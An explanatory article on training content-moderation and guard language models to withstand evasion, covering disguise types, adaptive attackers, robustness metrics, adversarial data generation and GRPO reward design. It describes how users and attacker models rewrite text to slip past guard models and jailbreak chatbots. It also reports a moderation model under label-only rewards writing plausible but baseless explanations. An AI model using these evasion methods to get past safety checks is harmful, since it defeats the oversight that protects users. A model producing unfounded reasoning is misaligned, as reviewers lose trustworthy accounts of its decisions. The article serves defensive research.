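# Content-moderation language models trained to withstand evasion

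## Moderation models and how people evade them

A moderation model is a language model that judges whether text breaks a safety policy, the written rules on what content a platform or an AI company forbids. Social networks, online shops and games use these models to check users' posts and messages, which are too numerous for human staff to read. AI companies use them to check what people type to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Some people practise evasion, which means rewriting blocked text until the model passes it while keeping it clear enough for other people to understand. Developers have begun to respond with adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs chosen or altered to make it err. A model trained on thousands of disguised gambling adverts will probably catch the next one of the same kind, but it is much less clear whether it will catch a kind of disguise that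 was absent from its training.

### What goes in and what comes out

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, set out the task as it looks at Meta. The input joins an instruction, the safety policy and the content under review. Account details can go in too, such as the user's bio, stated country and follower count. The model writes out its reasoning, gives a label (violation or no violation) and attaches a probability to it. The operator chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and flags the content when

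P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ.

Lowering the threshold τ flags more harmful text but also more harmless text, so the operator tunes τ on a separate set of labelled examples until the mix of errors is tolerable.

A guard model is a moderation model that screens the prompts and replies of another language model. DARWIN-Guard, the guard model in *DARWIN* (2026), receives instructions, a policy, a list of forbidden categories and the user's query in one message, and its first line of output is either "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, also has a middle label, "controversial". *SalamahBench* (2026) explains that it also outputs a harm category and, for replies, whether the chatbot refused. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), an operator can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode),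 which is a coarse way of moving the threshold. Qwen3Guard keeps its own fixed list of harms even when the operator supplies a different policy. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) instead applies the user's own rules and has to name the ones that the text breaks.

### Screening posts and guarding chatbots

The two jobs have a similar format but differ in ways that matter for evasion. A disguised post fails if human readers cannot decode it, whereas only the chatbot has to decode a disguised prompt. However, the attacker has to get past both the guard model and the chatbot. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count a jailbreak (an attempt to draw forbidden output from a chatbot) as successful against a guard model only if the guard model allows the exchange and the chatbot still produces the harmful answer.

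Platforms also have more time and people. They can automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to human reviewers with the model's reasons attached, as *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes. A chatbot's reply appears at once, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that no human moderator is involved at that moment. One version of Qwen3Guard therefore checks each token (a word or part of one) as the chatbot writes it. It flags the reply only when two tokens in a row look bad, so that a single error does not cut off a harmless answer.

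The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online moderation, applies to user-generated content, and *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) concludes that extending the idea of moderation to chatbots is "not self-evident". Robustness results likewise do not necessarily carry over between moderating user-generated content and moderating chatbots.

### Types of evasion

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts disguises into 11 classes and 33 sub-classes, based on how writers hide a meaning and how readers recover it. One expression can belong to several. Five broader types are enough to start with when training moderation models.

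The simplest way to evade moderation is to alter the spelling of words, for example by replacing letters with symbols. People can read the altered words almost as quickly, but a filter that matches exact words misses them.

Some writers evade moderation by swapping in a word or character that sounds the same or nearly the same, so that the text on the screen may have an innocent meaning. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts with such substitutions from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them offensive, and tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on them. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, flagged 54.4% of the offensive posts. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its rate from 43.6% to 37.2%, whereas adding a romanised transcription of the pronunciation raised it to 50%. These models are now old, but the results suggest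 that they lacked information about pronunciation, which more reasoning about the written characters did not supply.

Writers can also mix languages within a sentence. *Code Mixologist* (2026) reviews experiments in which chatbots often complied with mixed-language versions of harmful requests they would refuse in English, and complied more often as the number of languages grew.

Coded or euphemistic language gives an ordinary word a second meaning that the intended audience knows, without changing its spelling. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) reports coded terms in at least 11.05% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai.

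A writer who uses misleading context may not need to disguise any words. They can place a harmful request inside something that looks legitimate, or spread its meaning over several messages that are each unobjectionable alone. A model that judges one message at a time then has very little evidence of harm.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that disguising a message more heavily makes it harder both to detect and to understand. They took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, altered each one in seven ways and to five degrees, and asked language models to spot the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words. Code words were the strongest disguise against GPT-4o-mini, and on average fewer than three per sentence were enough to hide half of the misinformation. They were also among the hardest to undo. With just one code word,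 the model recovered the original only 40% of the time. Sentences with odd spellings mostly stayed readable, but the model still flagged more than 80% of them at the heaviest setting. The study used language models in place of human readers, which limits what it shows about understanding. A community with a shared slang will decode words that a model cannot, so a model's failure to recover the meaning is poor evidence that people would fail too.

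### Three test conditions

The same model can look strong or weak depending on how a test presents harmful text. The easiest test uses undisguised text. In a harder test, someone disguises each text once, and the model is run on that fixed set. The hardest test uses an adaptive attacker, who sees the model's decisions and revises the text after each rejection.

Some real users behave like adaptive attackers. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about two million chat messages on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, where a filter replaces blocked text with hash signs. They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages had been blocked repeatedly. These users kept rewording and resending their messages, refining their evasions as they learned what the filter would let through. A fixed test set does not capture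 this adaptation. The study cannot show how common the habit is, because it sampled only users with repeated blocks.

Papers' names for these conditions can be misleading. The "direct audit" baseline in *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) consists of posts that users had already disguised and that had escaped a platform's filters, so it belongs with text disguised once, although its name sounds like plain text.

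### Three kinds of training

Alibaba's moderation model Yuvion, described in *Yuvion LLM* (2026), goes through three kinds of training: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining is more of the next-token prediction from which a model first learned language, this time on text from the relevant field, such as moderation rules and slang. SFT trains the model on inputs paired with the desired answers, such as posts with their correct labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

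The usual reinforcement learning method in this area is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "policy" means the model being trained, not a set of safety rules. GRPO draws several answers to one input and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. An answer therefore counts as good only if it beats the average of the model's attempts at that input.

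### Measuring robustness

Unsafe recall is the share of harmful inputs that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. A system can have high precision and still miss most harmful inputs. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the moderation service on the social network Bluesky had a precision of 83.7% among the posts it had labelled, but a recall of only 22.2% in a random sample of posts.

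A moderation model can also fail by flagging too much. One that flags every post has perfect recall, however the harmful posts are disguised, but its false positive rate is 100%. If one post in a hundred is harmful, 99 of every 100 flags are wrong, so no platform could use it.

A model that flags everything can still do fairly well on the popular F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). On the RedNote posts, half of them offensive, such a model has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The best model that Guo and colleagues tested scored 0.672. The model that flags everything scores only 0.333 on macro F1, which averages the F1 for harmful text with the F1 for harmless text.

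Attack success rate is the share of harmful inputs for which an evasion gets past the moderation model. When a test allows repeated attempts on an input, one success is enough, so the rate depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the chatbot also gives the harmful answer. Their "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the guard model lets through, is the comparable measure.

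A rewrite that gets through but no longer means anything is hardly a success for the attacker. Yuvion's developers therefore multiply the bypass rate (the share of rewrites that the model passes) by a score for how well the rewrites keep their meaning. A lower result means a more robust model. Suppose an attacker produces 100 rewrites and 60 get through, 40 of them with a meaning score of 0.8 and 20 with 0.2. Those 60 have an average meaning score of (40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) / 60 = 0.6, so the combined score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Jian and colleagues' main measure is instead the share of all rewrites that get through with a meaning score of at least 0.5, which is 40% in this example.

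| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate alone | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Got through and stayed readable | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Combined score | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
| Combined score, with the 20 weak rewrites set to zero | (40 × 0.8) / 100 | 32% |

The last row matters because Yuvion's developers give no credit to rewrites too garbled for people to read, and a meaning score of 0.2 might fall under that rule. The combined score also depends on which rewrites are averaged. If the 40 blocked rewrites had a meaning score of 0.9 and were included, the average would rise to 0.72 and the combined score to 43%. The same attack on the same model can therefore produce quite different results, and figures from different papers are comparable only where the rules match. Because a model that flags everything gets a perfect 0% on every row, attack results also mean little without a false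 positive rate.

### What counts as unseen

Strictly speaking, an unseen attack is a type of evasion that was absent from training. Papers often claim robustness to "new" or "out-of-distribution" inputs based on tests that don't meet this definition.

The smallest step beyond the training data is a new example of a familiar type of evasion. Firoozfar and colleagues tested simple trained classifiers on such examples by placing all posts that shared a source keyword in either the training data or the test data. The classifiers were right about 68% of the time, while always answering that a post contained nothing coded would have been right 55% of the time. A new type of evasion is a larger step, as when a model trained on odd spellings has to handle misleading context.

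A moderation model can fail on a familiar type of evasion when a new attacker uses it. Guo and colleagues object that earlier tests of sound-alike disguise used substitutions from fixed rules, which are simpler and more predictable than the loose near-matches people invent. A model that catches the rule-based substitutions could still miss human-written ones.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard model can score well in English but much worse in other languages because it wasn't trained to make moderation judgements in them. More encouragingly, Firoozfar and colleagues put their list of disguises into the prompts of three language models, applied it unchanged to 800 Chinese reviews, and got better F1 scores than with any rival list. But they tested instructions in a prompt, so their result is little evidence about what a model retains from training.

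It is also hard to be sure that anything was absent from training. A type of disguise missing from the fine-tuning data may have appeared earlier, because large language models process a great deal of slang before any safety training begins, and Yuvion's continued pretraining deliberately includes rare evasive expressions. When a developer reports that adversarial training has made a model robust, it therefore matters what was new to the model in the test: the example, the type of evasion, the attacker or the language.

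## Building training data around evasion

How developers make a moderation model's training data largely determines which evasions will be new to the model. Real examples are scarce and take experts to decode, so developers use language models to produce many more by rewriting labeled texts. Rewriting changes the meaning of some texts, which makes their labels wrong. If only the harmful texts in the data are disguised, the model may learn to flag the disguise itself.

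### From an escaped post to a labelled example

Alibaba's researchers give the most detail on how they built two test sets, one in *Yuvion LLM* and the other by Jian and colleagues. Building training data with realistic evasion takes much the same steps, although the researchers do not say they built Yuvion's training data this way.

Jian and colleagues started by collecting 5,002 real posts that had got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users had later reported. A report suggests that at least one reader understood the post. But this method misses disguises that the platforms' filters caught and posts that nobody reported, such as adverts that only interested customers could decode.

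Next, a language model discards posts with no sign of rewriting. This saves the experts time, but it may also discard the disguised posts that language models are worst at recognising, which a moderation model most needs in its training data.

Five professional moderators then label the remaining posts with their category of harm, plain meaning and type of disguise. Two of them work independently on each post, and a third checks the result or settles disagreements. The category is the answer the model should give, and developers can compare later rewrites with the plain meaning. The disguise labels let them count their examples of each type and keep a whole type out of training to test the model on an unseen attack.

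This work is slow. Jian and colleagues' moderators each handled about 100 posts a day, for about 2.45 yuan a post. If checking a post takes as long as labeling it, reading 5,002 posts three times would take five people about 30 working days each.

Developers use language models to generate variants of harmful text that keep its meaning. Yuvion's developers get training variants from an attacker model that tries to get text past the current version of Yuvion, an automated search through different kinds of rewriting, and patterns in live traffic. They use the variants that evade Yuvion for reinforcement learning, so each round of training includes the current model's failures.

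### When a rewrite loses its meaning

A rewritten variant of a post normally keeps the original's label. If the rewriting turns an insult into gibberish, or a gambling advert into one for a board game, that label is wrong, and the model learns to flag harmless text.

Adversarial training makes this problem worse, because it favours texts that the current model passes, and a good model passes harmless text. Let e be the share of rewrites that have become harmless, s the share of harmless texts that the model passes, and b the share of harmful rewrites that it passes. Among the rewrites that get through, the share with a wrong label is

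e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)·b).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rewrites are no longer harmful, and that the model passes 95 of those and 180 (20%) of the 900 that still are. If a developer keeps all 275 as successful evasions, 35% of them will be harmless, although only 10% of the 1,000 rewrites were. If the model improves and passes only 5% of the harmful rewrites, the harmless share rises to 68%. As the model improves, developers therefore have to check more carefully that the examples it passes are still harmful.

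Jian and colleagues used a language model to produce their meaning scores and compared them with human judgements on a sample of rewrites that had got past moderation. When the score was at least 0.5, people agreed that the harm had survived in 83.8% of cases. In most of the disagreements across the sample, the model had underrated the harm. This is tolerable in a benchmark, where it makes the attacker look slightly weaker than it is. In training data, underrating the harm would only waste usable examples, but about one in six of the rewrites that scored at least 0.5 would still have the wrong label.

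### Yuvion's five kinds of data

Disguised text is only one of the five kinds of data that Yuvion's developers list.

| Kind of data | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | Preserves broad language skills | Question answering, reading comprehension |
| Safety-domain | Teaches the model about harms and rules | Categories of harm, judgements backed by a rule or evidence |
| Adversarial | Teaches it to recognise disguised harm | Sound-alike characters, misleading context |
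| Agentic | Teaches it to work in several steps with tools | Searches, tool calls, decisions based on what they return |
| Synthetic or expert-made | Covers rare and difficult cases | Hard policy cases, worked reasoning, data for scoring answers |

The last row describes the data's source and the other rows describe its content, so a disguised advert written by a language model could belong in two rows.

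The developers do not give the size of any of these groups or of the whole dataset, saying only that general text made up a "smaller proportion" of the continued pretraining data. They also do not say who labelled the training data, how many disguised examples came from real posts, or whether they disguised any harmless text. Without these details, another laboratory could follow the broad plan but could not reproduce the mixture.

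Yuvion's developers also did not measure how much the adversarial data add. They compared two intermediate versions of the model, one with some text about harms and rules in its continued pretraining and one without. Including that text raised the average score on in-house moderation tasks from 79.68 to 83.64, with most of the gain on recognising insults and meaningless text. Another comparison covers training with tools. Neither comparison includes a version trained on everything except disguised text, so readers cannot tell how much of Yuvion's robustness comes from its adversarial data and how much from its general knowledge of harms.

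### Disguising harmless text

If every oddly spelled post in the training data is harmful, the model can label all of them correctly from the spelling alone, without learning what they mean.

On a real platform, many harmless posts look odd too. People make typing errors, write in dialect, share jokes, and avoid certain words when discussing suicide or sex, even if what they say is allowed. If 1% of posts are harmful, a fifth of those are disguised, and 3% of harmless posts have odd spelling, then 100,000 posts include 200 disguised harmful ones and 2,970 oddly spelled harmless ones. If a model flagged every post with odd spelling, 94% of its flags would be wrong, but it would still score perfectly on a test made up entirely of disguised harmful posts.

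The remedy is to disguise harmless text in the same ways. Liwei Jiang and colleagues took this approach in WildJailbreak, a dataset of more than 262,000 prompts with replies, released in 2024. *AprielGuard* (2025), the software company ServiceNow's report on its guard model of the same name, describes four kinds of query in the dataset: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. If the four groups are balanced, the disguise alone does not help a model predict the label.

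This design can also reduce labelling work, because a disguised query can take its label from the plain query it was made from. But rewriting can add a harmful second meaning to a harmless query or remove the harm from a harmful one, so developers need to check the rewritten versions of both.

WildJailbreak consists of requests to chatbots, and training on it alone does not prepare a model for other kinds of harmful text. In *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small classifier on WildJailbreak. The classifier's F1 score was 0.946 on WildJailbreak's test data, but 0.638 on ToxicChat, which contains real users' chatbot queries, and 0.395 on ToxiGen, which contains machine-written text with implicit hate speech. Part of this gap may come from differences in what each dataset counts as harmful.

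A training set can contain all four kinds of text and still link disguise to harm. In *AprielGuard*, each of the 327,714 training examples has one label for safety and another for whether the user is trying to manipulate a chatbot. Only 21,076 examples, or 6%, are both safe and manipulative. Of the manipulative examples, 77% are unsafe, compared with 25% of the rest. Manipulative wording is therefore still a strong clue to harm, and the model can classify more of the training examples correctly by relying on it.

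The two separate labels help because the model can label a text as manipulative but harmless. An operator who blocks every text with either label loses that benefit. These counts concern attempts to manipulate a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions, so they do not measure how much harmless slang or odd spelling the data contain.

### Generating examples from written rules

Developers without real examples of evasion can start from their safety policy. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) explains how Roblox did this for its guard model, Roblox Guard 1.0. Anthropic also trained its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models from 2025, on text that language models generated from written rules.

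Roblox gave one language model the policy and had it generate prompts meant to draw forbidden output from a chatbot. Three other models generated replies, and larger models then labelled each exchange according to whether it broke the policy. This process produced 173,831 of the 384,233 training examples, or 45%. The developers took the rest from three public datasets and kept the original labels and categories. Reading the generated examples once would take five people almost 350 working days at the pace of Jian and colleagues' moderators, which helps explain why Roblox used language models to label them.

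The developers checked these judges against GPT-4o, which they had compared with human experts. GPT-4o caught 90.36% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.34% of harmless exchanges. If the judges are about as accurate on the training data, roughly 16,500 of the generated examples are mislabeled.

The judges found no violation in about a third of the generated exchanges, even though the prompts were attempted attacks. These examples teach the model that an attack can fail and produce a harmless reply, but not that an oddly worded prompt can itself be innocent.

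Two further techniques change the form of the training examples. The first adds explanations, which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for about two thirds of the training set. The second, "input inversion", varies the instructions and the order in which the answer gives its reasoning, label and category. Despite its name, it does not change the text under review, so it prepares the model for new instructions rather than for disguised content.

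Nandwana and colleagues also trained versions without each ingredient. The table shows F1 scores in per cent on three of their test sets.

| Test set | Full training | No generated data | No explanations | No input inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobloxGuard-Eval | 79.6 | 20.3 | 82.3 | 80.7 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| WildGuard replies | 80.6 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 78.0 |

RobloxGuard-Eval contains attacks by Roblox staff, labeled by policy experts. The drop to 20.3 is weak evidence about evasion because the test covers Roblox's own rules, and the generated data came from those same rules. The public datasets barely touch the matters they cover, such as requests for donations and sending users to other platforms. The drop on XSTest is more informative because that test includes harmless prompts with alarming words. It suggests that generated data can also help a model tell harmless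 text from harmful text. Explanations and input inversion had smaller and mixed effects, and the model did slightly better on RobloxGuard-Eval without either of them.

ServiceNow's developers work from a list of 16 kinds of harm and another of attack types. Language models write examples for the detailed entries under each heading. The developers discard any new example that is too close in meaning or wording to one they already have. This keeps the data varied, but it could also remove useful near-duplicates, such as a harmful and a harmless message that differ by a single word.

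Each generated example is labeled with the category the generator was asked to write. A language model and a keyword check remove cases in which the generator refused or wrote something safe. The developers also add typos, replace letters with numbers, paraphrase the text and change the word order. Making these changes equally often in safe and unsafe text helps keep the moderation model from treating odd spelling as a sign of harm.

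However, the developers describe adding the noise after the check for safe output, so a paraphrase that loses its harmful meaning could keep its old label. In a later step, a language model writes an explanation for each example, and the developers confirm that its verdict matches the label. This offers only weak protection against wrong labels because the model's instructions reveal the label. The developers choose the instructions according to the label, and for unsafe text they also include the categories the text violates.

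Both recipes depend on the kinds of evasion that the developers and their language models come up with. If a kind is missing from the lists and unfamiliar to the generating models, the training data will contain few or no examples of it, however much text the models write.

### Training with misleading examples

ADRAG, which Guo, Bian and colleagues developed at Apple, varies the examples shown with a text more than the text itself. Before judging a query, it looks up similar queries with known labels and adds them to the input, a technique called retrieval augmentation. These examples can supply missing context. A request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" looks alarming, for instance, but the examples can show that this is a song title. The examples can also mislead, as when a remark about disliking the colour black retrieves a racist sentence with similar words.

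The developers therefore train a "teacher" model on deliberately unreliable examples. An attacker model rewrites some of the retrieved queries. Other changes replace the search method or let in queries that are only loosely related. Finally, the developers alter characters and word order in both the query and the retrieved examples. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

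L_total = L_train + λ·L_adv,

where L_train measures the teacher's errors with the original retrieved examples, L_adv measures its errors with the altered ones, and λ sets how much the second part counts. A smaller "student" model then learns to reproduce the teacher's judgements, so that the system can answer within a few milliseconds.

Only the changes to characters and word order affect the query under review. ADRAG's training therefore adds few examples of coded language or misleading context beyond those in its source datasets. Those datasets also supply the labels, which the developers reduce to "safe" and "unsafe".

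The attacker model is rewarded for making the guard model mislabel a query, not for keeping the query's meaning. Its reward is zero if the guard model gives the right label y*, and 1 − s(y*) otherwise, where s(y*) is the probability the guard model gave to the right label. Because y* stays the same after a rewrite, the attacker can get as much reward for making a harmful query harmless as for disguising it. Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate by about 6%, and some of that gain may come from rewritten queries that no longer match their labels. The damage is limited because these rewrites serve as supporting examples, while the query being judged keeps its own correct label. The teacher mainly learns that its supporting examples can be wrong, which is partly what the training is meant to teach.

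With WildJailbreak as the only training data, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average F1 of 0.557 over six test sets. Adding retrieved examples raised it to 0.563, and training on altered examples as well raised it to 0.600. On Dynahate, a hate speech dataset, retrieval lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.471, and the retrieved examples had the opposite label for 71% of queries. Training on altered examples raised the score to 0.516, still below ordinary fine-tuning.

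ADRAG's main results include eight test sets that its developers call out-of-distribution, but the label may not fully fit. Their appendix says that the training portion of each dataset went into the collection ADRAG retrieves examples from. If that includes the eight, the system could look up labelled texts from the same sources as the test items, though not the test items themselves.

One practical advantage of retrieval against evasion is that operators can add examples of a new disguise to the collection without waiting to retrain the model. A reported query enters the collection only if it has a minimum number of labels and all of them agree. ADRAG can therefore adapt quickly to a disguise that someone has noticed, but it will not have these examples when it checks the first posts that use the disguise.

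## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on written safety policies

Yuvion is a moderation model built from Qwen3, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba. Its developers trained it in three stages, first on text about harms and rules, then on moderation tasks, and finally on tasks that involve tools and searches. Most of the training against evasion takes place in the second stage, which combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

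### Learning the rules before applying them

A general-purpose model can identify gambling, but it may not have learned how a particular shopping site distinguishes a card game from an advert for betting. The first stage supplies this background through continued pretraining. The training text in *Yuvion LLM* includes moderation rules and lists of harm categories and common violations.

The developers take facts from databases and write them out at several levels of detail. The shortest form is a triple, which explicitly states the relation between two things, such as "betting advert / belongs to / gambling". A longer form puts the same fact in an ordinary sentence, giving the model an example of how people might express it.

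Because this stage is next-token prediction, its loss is

L_CP = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where x_t is the token at position t and the sum covers every token in the training text. The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. None of this requires a judgement, so a model could learn to complete sentences about gambling rules and still pass an advert that breaks them.

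### What "risk-aware" fine-tuning adds

The model starts learning to make judgements in SFT. Each training example consists of a text x, an instruction I and a reference answer y. The loss is

L_SFT = −Σ_i Σ_ℓ log p(y_ℓ | y_1, …, y_(ℓ−1), x, I),

where i runs over the examples and ℓ over the tokens of each answer. The model reads the text and the instruction, but only the answer counts towards the loss.

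Yuvion's developers call this step "risk-aware", a name that describes the training examples. The step's formula is the standard one for fine-tuning a language model, with no term for risk and no extra weight for missed violations.

Yuvion learns several tasks in the same instruction format, such as judging a text, naming its category of harm, explaining which rule it breaks and answering questions about safety, whereas a plain classifier learns only to attach one label to each text. Yuvion's training examples also mix disguised harmful text with ordinary text. If a gambling advert and its disguised version have the same answer, the model can learn to rely on what they have in common rather than on their exact wording. The loss does not require this, because memorising both wordings would fit the training data equally well.

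The SFT loss is larger when the model gives the correct label a lower probability, so disguised examples that fool the model count for more than plain ones it already gets right. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label adds −ln 0.9 = 0.11 to the loss. If a disguise lowers the probability to 0.1, the label adds 2.30, about 22 times as much.

However, the loss also includes the explanation, which is much longer than the label. If the label is one token and the explanation is 60 more, with an average loss of 0.5 each, the explanation contributes 30 to the loss, while even the badly wrong label contributes only 2.30. A model can therefore lower this loss substantially by writing explanations that sound more like the references, with little improvement in its verdicts.

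SFT also penalises good answers that differ from the reference. Two moderators might justify the same decision in different words, but SFT would train the model towards only the version in the dataset. Yuvion's developers give this as a reason for adding reinforcement learning, particularly for ambiguous posts and attacks, where several answers may be acceptable but some are better than others.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

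Yuvion's developers use GRPO for this step. If r_g is the reward for answer y_g in a group of G, the answer's score relative to the group, called its advantage, is

A_g = (r_g − mean(r)) / std(r),

and the loss is

L_RL = −E[Σ_g A_g · p_new(y_g | x, I) / p_old(y_g | x, I)].

Here p_old is the answer's probability under the model that wrote it, p_new is its probability under the model being trained, and E is an average over the training inputs. Lowering this loss makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The version Liu and colleagues use at Meta also keeps the ratio of the two probabilities close to 1, so that one group of answers cannot change the model too much. Yuvion's published formula has no such limit, although the developers may have left it out for simplicity.

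Suppose the model judges a harmful post four times. Three answers flag it and earn a reward of 1, and one allows it and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. The advantages always add up to zero, so training pushes against the one wrong answer three times as strongly as it pushes toward each of the three correct ones.

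If all four answers flag the post, or all four pass it, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the post.

Yuvion's reward is based on the correctness of the decision, its consistency with the safety policy, the quality of the reasoning, and the model's reliability under attack or on complicated inputs. The developers do not give weights for these parts or explain how they score them. The reliability part is particularly hard to interpret because reliability shows only across many answers, not in a single one. The developers might give a bonus for correct answers on disguised text, or they might check whether the model's verdict stays the same after a rewrite. These two methods would train somewhat different behaviour.

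### Which inputs teach the model most

The worked example shows that GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this precise for rewards of 0 or 1. If k of the G answers are correct, the update from that input is

σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G,

where s₊ is the average change to the model that would make the correct answers more likely, and s₋ is the same for the wrong answers. With four answers, σ is 0.5 when two are correct, 0.43 when one or three are, and 0 when all or none are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) has a related proof that the largest possible update grows in proportion to σ. The actual size also depends on how much the right and wrong answers differ, so an even split does not guarantee a large update.

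If the model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group earn the same reward is p^G + (1 − p)^G. The table shows this chance for groups of eight, with examples of text that might lead to each value of p.

| Possible input | Chance of a right answer | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded violation | 99% | 92% |
| Evasion that rarely works | 80% | 17% |
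| Evasion that works half the time | 50% | 0.8% |
| Evasion that nearly always works | 5% | 66% |
| Evasion that always works | 0% | 100% |

A developer who runs GRPO on plainly worded violations would waste most of the computation. Bay and Yearick calculated that even on a varied set of 215,608 maths problems, 44% of groups of eight answers would provide no signal. This is one reason to train the model on rewrites that have recently evaded it, as Yuvion's developers do. These rewrites are more likely to produce groups with both right and wrong answers, but once the model reliably catches a rewrite, it has little more to learn from it.

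The table's last rows are less encouraging because an evasion that always works provides no correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes an experiment with 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, leaving mostly a penalty for drifting from the original model. Liu and colleagues switch this penalty off, and Yuvion's formula does not include it, so such inputs would have no effect in their setups.

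Sampling more answers per input helps when the model is occasionally right, but it takes more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 answers capture 95% of the available signal for an input the model gets right half the time, while an input it gets right 5% of the time needs 69.

GRPO alone provides little training signal when a disguise is so unfamiliar that the model cannot decode it. SFT does not have this weakness, because the correct answer comes from the dataset and the loss is highest when the model assigns that answer a low probability. SFT can therefore introduce the model to disguises it never recognises, and GRPO can then make occasional successes more consistent.

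### What a reward can check

Yuvion's third stage prepares the model for cases that take several steps, such as checking a trademark complaint against both the text and the pictures in a product listing. For tool use, the reward depends on how well the model's tool calls match correct ones, with up to 1 point for the format and between −3 and 3 for the choice of tool and its settings. For searches, it depends on a language model's judgment of the final answer and on whether each search or page visit worked. Much of this training restores skills that the model had lost. On a test of tool calls, the original Qwen3 scored 64.69%, and the model scored 45.07% after supervised fine-tuning and 66.16% after the tool and search training. Scores on in-house moderation tasks rose by a point or less.

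A program can check whether a tool call is correct, but there is no similar check, or "safety compiler" as Liu and colleagues put it, for the reasoning behind a moderation decision. The final label is easy to check, so it is tempting to reward only that.

When Liu and colleagues did so, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving little but the verdict. A separate judge model found fewer factual errors in them, but mainly because short explanations contain fewer claims to get wrong. Starting with SFT kept the explanations well structured, but the model increasingly wrote plausible reasons that fitted the correct label and had no basis in the content or the rules.

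The quality of a model's explanation matters even when its verdict is right. If the model flags a disguised advert, the explanation is one of the few clues to whether it decoded the disguise or merely reacted to the odd spelling. A human reviewer may also rely on the explanation to decide what to do with the post.

Some developers reward intermediate steps that they can check. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a model that monitors AI agents and must fetch the relevant safety policy before judging an agent's actions. The reward depends on the format, the choice of policy and the verdict, but not on the written reasons. It therefore measures whether the model fetched the right policy, but not whether the model applied it properly.

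Developers can also have a language model score the reasoning and add its score to the reward. But a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict can then receive a higher total reward than a clumsy argument for the right one. An October 2026 paper on a different guard model, also called *AdaGuard*, suggests how this can happen. When developers add up several rewards before calculating advantages, the reward that varies most within the group dominates the result. That model's developers therefore normalise each reward separately before combining them.

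The table gives a hypothetical example of this for a harmful post. Answers A, B and C correctly flag the post, and D passes it. A correct verdict earns 1 point, and a judge scores the reasoning out of 10. The last three columns give the advantages under different rules for combining the two scores.

| Answer | Verdict | Reasoning | Simple sum | Parts normalised separately | Reasoning score cut to a quarter if the verdict is wrong |
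|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −0.70 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −0.30 | +0.23 | +1.51 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −0.70 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| D | 0 | 9 | +1.71 | −0.02 | −1.31 |

With a simple sum, training would make the wrong verdict more likely and all three right ones less likely. Separate normalisation removes almost all of the reward for D, but D still scores higher than A and C. The last column adapts a rule from *MedGuardBench* (2026), which trains a guard model to judge whether medicines are safe for particular patients. Under that rule, a wrong verdict cuts the points for naming the right risks to a quarter. Applying it to the reasoning score here gives D clearly the lowest score.

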